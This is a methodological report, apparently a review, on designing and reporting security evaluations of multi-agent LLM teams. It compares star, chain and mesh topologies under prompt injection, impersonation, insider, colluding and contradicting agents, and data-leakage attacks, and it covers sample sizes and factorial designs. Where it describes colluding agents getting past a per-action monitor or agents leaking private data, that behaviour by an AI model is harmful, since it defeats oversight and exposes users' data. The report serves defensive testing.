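A scenario in which attacks almost never or almost always succeed can hide differences between designs, just as a very weak or very strong attacker can. For example, if switching from a star to a chain doubled the odds of a successful attack (successes divided by failures) in every scenario, the success rate would change very little in scenarios where it was already close to 0% or 100%.

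| Star | Chain | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 98% | 99% | 1 point |

The chain is equally harmful in all three rows by this measure, but a tester would probably notice the harm only in the middle row. Finding no difference on very easy or very hard attacks is therefore weak evidence about attacks of intermediate difficulty.

In the leakage study, disclosure to added agents in the hierarchy reached 52.2 per cent with a stronger attacker. Ogundoyin and Ikram describe this as a rise from zero in the original two-agent team, but that team has no added agents, so its rate has to be zero. The comparison shows that adding agents creates new places for data to go. The original team also leaked data, with unauthorised disclosures of some kind in about 60 per cent of scenarios.

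The ceiling appears when disclosure is measured for each piece of data on its way to an added agent. Without a filter, each of the five larger teams disclosed between 97.6 and 98.0 per cent of these pieces. There is almost no difference between topologies on this measure because it excludes cases in which the data never headed towards an added agent.

### Attacks tuned to one setting

A direct prompt injection in *TAMAS* names both the tool and the agent that should use it. One example instructs a legal team to extract session tokens with one of the legal research agent's tools. The same prompt would fail in the healthcare scenario because neither the agent nor the tool exists there, so the failure would not be evidence of how secure the healthcare team is. Replay tests between models have a similar problem.

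An attack can also fail everywhere in one study and work in another. In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar and colleagues tested an insider that relied only on persuasion, and it never succeeded in any domain, with any model or in any type of team. They suggest that current agents are relatively robust to persuasion. Yet an insider in Ju and colleagues' debates did considerable damage through persuasion alone. That insider had been trained to persuade, and its teammates were debating answers, whereas the agents in *TAMAS* were carrying out tasks with tools. Either difference could explain the gap, so the *TAMAS* result is weak evidence that persuasion is harmless.

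A tuned attack can sometimes transfer. The debate attack still worked on four question sets not used in its training, but those tests kept the debate format, so they don't show that the attack would work on a team that handles refunds.

### A different mix of scenarios

An average over several kinds of task depends on how much weight each kind gets. With weights *w* that add up to 1, the overall rate for a design is

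overall rate = *w*(browser) × browser rate + *w*(coding) × coding rate + *w*(desktop) × desktop rate

The next table applies this to the rates of completed harm that Hagag and colleagues measured for GPT-4o teams with four specialists. On browser tasks, the rate was 31.0 per cent for the star and 16.0 per cent for the chain. The corresponding rates were 17.5 and 42.5 per cent on coding tasks, and 9.1 and 15.9 per cent on desktop tasks.

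| Browser, coding and desktop weights | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 19.2% | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| 33%, 53% and 14% | 20.7% | 29.9% | 15.1% |
| 80%, 10% and 10% | 27.5% | 18.6% | 9.0% |

The two rows use the same measurements but weight them differently. With equal weights, the star looks safer than the chain, but the chain looks safer for a company whose agents spend 80 per cent of their time in a browser.

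The middle row shows the result a tester would get by pooling all the runs. The three benchmarks contain 100, 160 and 44 harmful tasks, so coding gets more than half the weight simply because its benchmark is the largest, which is a poor reason to choose a star.

The star becomes the more dangerous design once browser tasks make up just over half of the total, if the rest are split equally between coding and desktop tasks. The threshold rises to 63 per cent if the rest are all coding tasks and falls to 31 per cent if they are all desktop tasks.

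Neither comparison between star and chain is certain. With equal weights, the star's rate is 5.6 points lower than the chain's (95 per cent interval from 12 points lower to 1 point higher). With 80 per cent browser tasks, it is 8.8 points higher (interval from 1 point lower to 18 points higher). The evidence that the task mix matters is stronger, because the difference between star and chain shifts by 14 points from one mix to the other, with an interval of about 8 to 21.

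The mesh has the lowest average in all three rows, so the mix would not change the choice for someone who could use a mesh. With 80 per cent coding tasks, however, the star's average would be about half a point lower than the mesh's, a difference well within the error.

A mix can also vary within a single run. Ogundoyin and Ikram scripted several kinds of turn into their agents' conversations, including one in which an agent asks another to confirm a specific private value. These questions made up 8 per cent of all turns and 58 per cent of those that disclosed the value. Without these questions, about 1.7 per cent of turns would have disclosed it instead of 3.6 per cent, assuming the other turns stayed the same.

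### Do rankings agree across attacks and frameworks?

*TAMAS* ran the same attacks on five teams, which allows a fairly direct check. Three teams used AutoGen. One had an orchestrator, one worked in a fixed sequence, and in the third, Swarm, each agent chose which agent went next. The other two used CrewAI, one with an orchestrator and one in sequence. The table gives average attack success rates for the seven models that ran on all five teams.

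| Attack | AutoGen, orchestrator | AutoGen, sequence | AutoGen, Swarm | CrewAI, orchestrator | CrewAI, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 81% | 89% | 82% | 60% | 52% |
| Impersonating an authority | 81% | 91% | 89% | 67% | 61% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 31% | 69% | 59% | 35% | 43% |
| Byzantine agent | 43% | 50% | 51% | 49% | 58% |
| Colluding agents | 5% | 13% | 3% | 12% | 8% |
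| Contradicting agents | 11% | 24% | 13% | 21% | 33% |

In AutoGen, the orchestrated team did better than the sequential team against every attack. In CrewAI, it did better against three and worse against three. Against impersonation, where the attacker pretends to be someone like an administrator, the orchestrated team did better with all seven models in AutoGen but worse with six of the seven in CrewAI, so the reversal hardly depends on the model.

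Kavathekar and colleagues attribute CrewAI's generally better safety to its assigning agents their tasks at the start instead of during the run. They didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for why adding an orchestrator would help in one framework and hurt in the other.

An overall score hides most of these differences. *TAMAS* combines refusals, failed attempts and successful attacks into a safety score from 0 to 100, which averages 37 for CrewAI's orchestrated team and 36 for its sequential team. Despite the similar averages, one team is about 12 points worse when two agents contradict each other, and the other is about 8 points worse under direct injection.

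The choice of models can change how the teams rank too. Three more models ran only on AutoGen, and including them makes the orchestrated team the most vulnerable of the three under direct injection, at 82 per cent, compared with 79 for the sequential team and 68 for Swarm. Two Gemini models cause this change because they immediately refused the injected request in 28 to 54 per cent of runs in the sequential and Swarm teams, but in at most 2 per cent with an orchestrator.

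Models also rank differently in the two frameworks. Under indirect injection, attacks on AutoGen's orchestrated team succeeded 12 per cent of the time with the two GPT models in the table and 39 per cent with the five open models. In CrewAI's orchestrated team, attacks succeeded more often with the GPT models, at 41 per cent compared with 33 per cent for the open models.

The 2025 paper doesn't report rates by domain, so it is unknown whether any of these rankings holds in all five domains. Domain rates for a single model and team would be very imprecise, because with ten cases per attack in each domain, one case would move the rate by 10 percentage points. Each domain also has its own agents and tools, so a difference between healthcare and finance might not be due to the subject.

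### The same topology in different software

In their leakage study, Ogundoyin and Ikram tested six teams: a two-agent team, a seven-agent star, a seven-agent hierarchy, and peer-to-peer teams (meshes) of four, seven and ten agents. They ran the teams without an attacker, with an outside attacker and with an inside one, in scenarios covering corporate, legal, financial and healthcare work.

In the main test, with the Qwen3-32B model and LangGraph, hierarchical teams disclosed data to added agents most often and star teams did so least often. Team size made almost no difference, with rates of 45.6, 44.1 and 44.7 per cent for peer-to-peer teams of four, seven and ten agents.

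Ogundoyin and Ikram then repeated the test with other models and with AutoGen. The table shows the range of rates across the five larger teams.

| Model | Framework | Lowest and highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | LangGraph | 57.1% to 65.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | LangGraph | 35.3% to 49.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | AutoGen | 20.2% to 37.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | LangGraph | 21.4% to 23.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | LangGraph | 9.3% to 11.5% |

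Neither the rates nor the ranking of team structures carries over between models and frameworks. None of the other three models had the same pronounced peak in the hierarchy. With Qwen3-32B on AutoGen, the peer-to-peer teams were the worst, and the hierarchy's rate was 24.7 per cent, half its rate on LangGraph.

The likely reason is that the frameworks pass information differently. In some runs, at least one added agent was in direct contact with the agent that held the data, while in others the data had to go through an intermediate agent first. On AutoGen, the disclosure rate was 34.0 per cent with direct contact and 2.8 per cent without it. On LangGraph, it was 55.9 per cent with direct contact and 60.3 per cent without it.

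LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read, so the data is still available after several steps. In AutoGen, the data travels further only if each agent repeats it in its own message. The software therefore influences whether data persists along the routes that the topology allows. This difference fits the results well, although Ogundoyin and Ikram note that scheduling and other differences between the frameworks may contribute.

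Ogundoyin and Ikram don't publish a separate topology ranking for each domain, so readers can't tell whether the hierarchy is the worst design for both legal work and finance. They warn against comparing the domains' overall rates because the runs differ in length. In their evaluation of a filter for private data, nearly all the finance and healthcare runs had one turn, while most legal runs had three or more. In a separate analysis, the average number of private values disclosed per run rose from 0.02 after one turn to 0.24 after three. Legal work could therefore appear to disclose much more private data than finance just because its conversations are longer.

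### Findings that carried over

Some results held across test conditions. In the leakage study's main test, the topology ranking was the same at all three attacker levels. Disclosure to added agents was 34 to 39 per cent in the star, 43 to 48 per cent in the peer-to-peer teams and 50 to 52 per cent in the hierarchy. The gap between frameworks with high and low leakage also remained when Ogundoyin and Ikram varied how randomly the model chose its words. Four frameworks leaked more than 20 per cent of the time at every setting, and the other four leaked less than 1 per cent of the time.

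One result in *TAMAS* held in both AutoGen and CrewAI. In the attack where two agents contradict each other, the orchestrated team had a lower attack success rate than the sequential team with all ten models in AutoGen and all seven in CrewAI. These 17 comparisons are not independent, because every model faced the same 50 cases and seven of the models appear twice. The judge was also least reliable for this attack, with an F1 score against human labels of 75 out of 100, compared with 100 for prompt injection.

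Under indirect injection, AutoGen's orchestrated team did better than Swarm with all ten models. It also did better than the sequential team with nine models and tied with it on the tenth. In CrewAI, the orchestrated team did better than the sequential team with five of seven models. These results support the claim that orchestrated teams tend to be safer against indirect injection, but not that they are safer in general, because impersonation gave the opposite result in CrewAI.

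Several of these successes come from tests that changed only one thing, such as the attacker or the model's randomness.

### What a test of transfer has to hold fixed

*ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of the problem. It studies agents that defend computer networks, not teams under attack, but the same reasoning applies. It describes an evaluation as five parts, (*A*, *E*, *O*, π, *P*).

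| Part | Meaning | Refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | What the attacker intends | Get a forbidden refund |
| *E* | The environment | The order database and payment system |
| *O* | What the agents can observe there | Messages and order records |
| π | How the agents act on what they observe | The four agents and their instructions |
| *P* | The rules they must follow | Who may approve and send payments |

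To test transfer, a researcher keeps *A*, π and *P* fixed and changes *E*, which also changes *O*. The loss of performance is what Barbieri and colleagues call the transferability gap. They calculate the change separately for each measure:

change = score in the new environment − score in the old environment

One score is not enough because a defender's score can depend on the log format. In one experiment, researchers recorded a single simulated ransomware attack in three log formats and gave the logs to two simple rule-based defenders. Both detected all five stages of the attack in every format. But one format puts a program and its network connection in separate rows, and there one defender could identify the responsible program in only three of the five stages. Its score for identifying programs fell from 1.00 to 0.60. The other defender matched up the rows and kept its score of 1.00.

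The experiment covered one attack and 11 recorded events, so it demonstrates the method but can't show how common such gaps are. It does distinguish evidence that was lost from evidence that was not used, because all three formats contained the information.

Keeping *A* fixed means keeping the attacker's intention, even if the wording changes. Barbieri and colleagues adapt the commands, addresses and file paths to each environment, since the same attack needs different commands on Windows and Linux. Replaying the exact text may lose the intention, for example if the text requires a tool that the new team doesn't have. For attacks on teams, a tester also has to fix the attacker's budget and the success check, neither of which is among the five parts.

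When Hagag and colleagues moved from browser to coding tasks, the harmful requests, the specialists' roles and their tools all changed. The ranking reversed, but the comparison can't show which change was responsible. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran a more controlled comparison, switching from LangGraph to AutoGen while keeping the scenarios, model, permissions and leak detector the same. They could then trace much of the difference in the hierarchy to what happened when data had to pass through an intermediate agent.

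## How should such an evaluation be designed and reported?

A tester should vary several factors together, because the effect of one often depends on another, and should calculate how many runs are needed before starting. Fully testing even a modest set of designs for the refund team takes more than 20,000 runs. Smaller experiments are possible, but each leaves some differences undetectable or impossible to tell apart.

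Suppose the shop's tester wants to compare teams of 4, 8 and 12 agents, arranged as a star, a chain or a mesh. The insider may be an intake, policy or payment agent, and the team may handle refunds, warranty claims, account changes or supplier invoices. Team size, arrangement, the insider's role and the team's task are the factors, and the possible values of each factor are its levels. A factorial experiment tests every combination of levels. Each combination is a cell, and this experiment has 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 108 cells.

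### Main effects and interactions

A smaller example with two factors and invented attack success rates shows why the combinations matter.

| | Hostile policy agent | Hostile intake agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Chain | 20% | 15% | 17.5% |

The main effect of a factor is the average change it makes across the levels of the other factors. Switching from star to chain lowers the rate by 2.5 points on average. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Switching to the chain raises the rate by 10 points when the policy agent is hostile and lowers it by 15 points when the intake agent is hostile, so the interaction is 25 points, ten times the main effect.

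A tester who changes one factor at a time would start with the star and a hostile policy agent (10 per cent), try the chain (20 per cent), then go back to the star and try a hostile intake agent (30 per cent). These results suggest that the chain with a hostile intake agent would be the worst combination, at about 40 per cent. The tester never runs that combination, so they don't find out that its real rate is 15 per cent.

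*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a framework for building such tests, reports that the effect of a defence depended heavily on the attack. In its coding tests, a monitor that checked each action cut the success rate of one compromised agent from 72 to 12 per cent, but colluding pairs succeeded in 30 per cent of runs with or without it. The monitor's effects on the two attacks differ by 60 percentage points (95 per cent interval 40 to 80), so the main effect, an average fall of 30 points, describes neither. The 60-point difference somewhat overstates the contrast, because a rate that starts at 30 per cent can't fall by 60 points. Even so, a tester who tried the monitor only against a single compromised agent would have missed its failure against collusion.

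Interactions don't always matter this much. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of a single agent, such as planning, memory and tools, on ordinary questions. A formula that added up each component's separate effect predicted combinations it hadn't been fitted to better than one that also included every pairwise interaction. But tool use accounted for 70 per cent of the components' total effect, so the simpler formula could predict well even if it got the smaller components' effects wrong. Adding self-reflection to a tool-using agent lowered its score with an 8-billion-parameter model and raised it with a 70-billion-parameter one, although the larger model's result comes from a single run of 100 questions.

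An evaluation can also vary which model acts as the judge. *EO-Agents* (2026) tested a pipeline of three agents (a filter, a generator and a judge) with either of two models in each role, which gives eight combinations. The refund test could add a second judge without any new runs, because that judge can grade the stored records.

### The cost of 108 cells

The usual test for a difference works at the 5 per cent level, which means accepting a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when two rates are really equal. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and testers usually aim for 80 per cent. The number of independent runs per cell is then roughly

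*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

By this formula, telling 10 per cent from 20 per cent takes 196 runs per cell. *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, a table from the MRC CBU research unit in Cambridge, gives 201. It gives 64 for telling 10 from 30 per cent and 389 for telling 40 from 50 per cent. With 200 runs in each of 108 cells, the refund test needs 21,600 runs.

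The cost of a run varies greatly. Li and colleagues used about 8,100 GPU-hours for 240,000 team runs with fairly small open models. At that rate, the refund test's 21,600 runs would take about 730 GPU-hours. At the expensive end, *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) estimates $5,200 for 675 attempts at video-game puzzles and the associated coding, or just under $8 each. The refund test would cost about $166,000 at that price, though a refund case should be much shorter than a game.

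These figures assume independent runs. With ten runs of each case and the correlation of 0.3 from the earlier example, each cell needs 740 runs and the whole experiment about 80,000. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a programming benchmark, gave each model 16 attempts at each of 84 tasks, or 1,344 attempts in total, but could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more between a typical pair of models.

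A power calculation can easily use the wrong unit. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) treated pairs of runs as independent in its power calculation and recommended 72 pairs per model. Those pairs came from only 36 tasks, and the paper later concluded that its planned power did not apply.

The tester needs 200 runs per cell only to compare individual cells. A comparison of the star with the chain across all conditions can pool 36 cells for each, so six runs per cell, or 648 in total, would be enough to detect a 10-point main effect. Interactions require many more runs. With two factors at two levels each and rates around 15 per cent, detecting a 10-point main effect takes about 400 runs in total, and detecting a 10-point interaction takes about 1,600.

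Running fewer attempts per cell is risky. With 50 per cell, the tester would have only a 29 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 10 and 20 per cent. The measured gap would have to be at least 14 points to count as significant, so any significant result would overstate the true 10-point gap.

### What cheaper designs give up

**Pairing.** The tester can reduce the number of cases needed by giving both teams the same cases and comparing the results case by case. This saves more when the teams tend to fail on the same cases. If the star fails on 10 per cent of cases and the chain fails on those and another 10 per cent, about 70 cases are enough instead of 200. If their failures are unrelated, pairing saves almost nothing. Pairing also can't be used to compare refunds with supplier invoices, which have no cases in common.

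A paired test should not count repeats of the same case as extra evidence. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compares ways of dividing a tax task among agents. To avoid this problem, it averages the five repeats of each of its 40 cases, compares those averages, and calculates the uncertainty by resampling whole cases.

**Fractional designs.** A fractional factorial runs only a chosen part of the cells. With two sizes, two structures and two positions, the tester could run four of the eight cells:

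| Agents | Structure | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Star | Payment |
| 4 | Chain | Policy |
| 8 | Star | Policy |
| 8 | Chain | Payment |

Each level appears twice, so the tester can estimate all three main effects, but only by assuming no interactions. Suppose attacks succeed 10 per cent of the time everywhere except in chains of eight, where they succeed 30 per cent of the time whichever agent is the insider. The two cells with a payment insider then average 20 per cent, and the two with a policy insider average 10 per cent. The tester would conclude that payment agents are more dangerous insiders, when the difference is caused by an interaction between size and structure.

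*Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes the same trade-off in a floor-wax experiment that tested five ingredients in 8 runs instead of 32. Each main effect in that design cannot be separated from one or two interactions. This makes it a poor fit for agent teams, because the best structure often changes with the task or the attacker's position. Larger fractions are safer, and *Fractional Factorial Designs for Experiments With Factors at Two and Three Levels* (Connor and Young, 1961) lists designs that keep all main effects and two-factor interactions separate, provided that interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

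The tester could start with a screening stage that drops the middle level of size, structure and position, which leaves 32 cells, and run each cell 25 times. These 800 runs are enough to detect main effects of about 7 points and two-factor interactions of about 14. The tester then picks, say, six cells that matter for the decision and runs each 200 times on new cases. The total is 2,000 runs, less than a tenth of the full design. The screening stage will miss smaller interactions and anything peculiar to the middle levels, such as a weakness that only teams of eight have.

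The second stage has to use new runs because the first stage offers many chances to find a difference by luck. Comparing all 108 cells in the full design with each other would take 5,778 tests, and about 290 would look significant at the 5 per cent level even if all the cells were equally safe. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across every comparison, including those a user might prefer to leave out. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared five team designs on about 100 forecasting questions, and none of the ten pairwise differences was significant after correction.

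### Factors that change together

The tester can add agents without adding roles by using copies. The team of four has one intake, one records, one policy and one payment agent, the team of eight has two of each, and the team of twelve has three of each. To test the effect of roles, the tester keeps the team size at eight and compares these specialists with eight agents that can each do every job.

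*TCARD* (2026) applies the same idea to prompts. Every prompt it tested used exactly three of 15 components, so the prompts differed in which components they had but not in how many. Testing 21 of the 455 possible combinations was enough to screen the components.

The number of messages is harder to hold fixed. If every agent writes to every other once per round, 4 agents send 12 messages per round and 12 agents send 132. The small team would need 11 rounds to send as many messages as the large team sends in one. The tester can therefore run one comparison with equal rounds and another with equal messages. If the larger team is more vulnerable in both, neither the difference in messages nor the difference in rounds can fully explain the result.

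Structure and position also change together, since the intake agent is at the centre of the star but at one end of the chain. A second star with the policy agent at the centre would show whether the danger comes from the intake agent's job or its central position.

The choice of prompts also depends on the purpose of the comparison. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that a comparison of models should use the same surrounding software and planning method for all of them, while a comparison of complete systems can let each system use its own. Similarly, the tester should use the same prompts for the star and the chain when measuring the effect of structure, but the best available prompts for each when deciding which team to buy.

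### Average or worst position?

Teams can rank differently by their average rate across attacker positions than by their rate at the worst position. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, the six-agent star's rate was 65 per cent with the attacker at the centre and 24 per cent with the attacker at the edge. Because five of the six positions are at the edge, the star's average is about 31 per cent, slightly lower than the fully connected team's 33 per cent, but its worst rate is about twice as high as that team's. *Topology Matters* (2025), a study of data leaks between agents, concluded that the attacker's placement mainly scales each topology's rate up or down. That can't be relied on when comparing a structure that has a centre with one that doesn't.

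The average across attacker positions is the right figure when the attacker can't choose where to enter, for example if one agent happens to come from a compromised supplier. If the attacker can choose, or if the shop could not survive a single successful attack, the result for the worst position is more appropriate. The average should give more weight to positions that an attacker is more likely to reach. Li and colleagues call the damage that hostile content does on a link the link's criticality, and a particular attacker's ability to get content there its exposure.

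Picking the worst position from noisy results makes that position look more vulnerable than it is. Suppose the true attack success rate is 20 per cent at every position and the tester runs 50 attacks at each. The highest measured rate will average about 26 per cent in a team of four and about 29 per cent in a team of twelve. The larger team looks more vulnerable only because the tester has more results to pick from.

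To avoid this, the tester can use half of the cases to find the worst position and the other half to measure it. Li and colleagues similarly ranked links on one set of tasks, tested the ranking on another set and then swapped the two. The estimate from the second half is fair for the chosen position, but it may understate the true worst case if the tester chose the wrong position from the first half.

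### A crossed suite: CoSec

*CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether an agent keeps information within the right community, meaning a group of people and agents with its own files and access rules. Its main suite crosses several factors to produce 112 scenarios (2 × 2 × 4 × 7). The information must either stay with certain people inside one community or not pass from one community to another, and it belongs either to the agent's own user or to someone else. The four kinds of attack are direct requests, instructions hidden in content, false memories, and a series of steps that look harmless one by one, with seven variants of each.

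Crossing the kinds of attack with the systems tested reveals interactions that an average would hide. Chen and colleagues tested 13 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the agent. On average, the four kinds of attack caused privacy violations at similar rates, from 58 to 70 per cent. But with GPT-5.6 Sol on the Hermes harness, hidden instructions succeeded in 10 per cent of scenarios and the series of harmless-looking steps in 85 per cent. MiniMax M2.5 on OpenClaw was weakest against direct requests and false memories, at 71 per cent each.

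The 2 × 2 × 4 × 7 suite is not fully crossed. Each of the four kinds of attack has its own seven variants, so there are 28 different attacks, and "variant 3" has no meaningful main effect. The first two factors are also confounded with the setting, because each of their four combinations has only one setting, with its own people, files and subject.

| | Agent's own user | Someone else |
|---|---|---|
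| Within one community | Finance | Credentials |
| Between communities | Health | Health |

If agents leaked more between communities than within one, the cause could be the community boundary or the medical data. Finding out which would require several stories for each combination of boundary and data type.

*CoSec* holds most of the factors in this report fixed. Each scenario tests one agent, and the other participants send scripted messages over eight turns, so team size and topology don't vary. The attackers can't adapt, and each combination of model and harness has one scored run per scenario. The results are useful to someone choosing a harness for a single agent in a shared workspace, but they can't help the refund shop choose between a star and a chain topology.

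### What a report should state

A reader who wants to know whether a result applies to another system needs at least the following:

- **The team:** the exact number of agents, with the model, role, tools and memory of each, and who can write to whom.
- **The attacker:** where it enters, what it knows, what it can change, how many attempts it gets and whether it adapts.
- **The success check:** the event that counts as harm, who or what decides that it happened, and how often that judge is wrong.
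- **The counts:** successes and eligible attempts for every cell, the number of distinct cases and repeats, and the runs left out.
- **The comparisons:** results without the attack and on ordinary tasks, and everything else that changed between the designs compared.
- **The choices:** which comparisons the tester planned in advance, and how the tester selected any "worst" result.
- **The membership:** who can add or remove agents, and whether anyone did so during the test.

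Yang and colleagues also want testers to record the model specification, the execution settings, the state of the environment and the version of the success check for each run. Providers update their models, so a later tester can't repeat a run without knowing which model version it used.

### Teams whose members change

Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations, 42 of which kept the same agents throughout. The other two let the system create a few new agents, all under one administrator. These tests provide little evidence about a system that agents from other companies can join.

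Results that depend on the share of hostile agents are the most fragile. Suppose a test shows that a team of ten can withstand two insiders, or 20 per cent. If anyone can register an agent, an attacker who adds five more controls 7 of 15, or 47 per cent. The earlier result still holds for the team tested, but the team's protection now depends on its admission rules, which the test did not cover. Yang and colleagues make the same point about claims based on the share of malicious agents, and recommend testing how agents join, gain trust and lose access.

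*CoSec* covers part of this in 96 further scenarios, where people join or leave, roles change, or communities merge or split before the attack. Results from the fixed scenarios did not reliably predict results from the changing ones. MiniMax M2.5 on OpenClaw violated privacy in 40 per cent of the fixed scenarios and 65 per cent of the changing ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol on Hermes fell from 67 to 42 per cent. The changing scenarios use only four of the 28 attacks, so some of the difference may come from the attacks rather than the changes.

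In 19 per cent of the failures that Chen and colleagues classified in the changing scenarios, the agent kept honouring a permission that someone had lost. Real systems may do worse, because each scenario has only one change, which the agent learns about from a trusted notice. In an open system, an agent might first have to work out that a member has left, and that member's notes could still be in the shared file.
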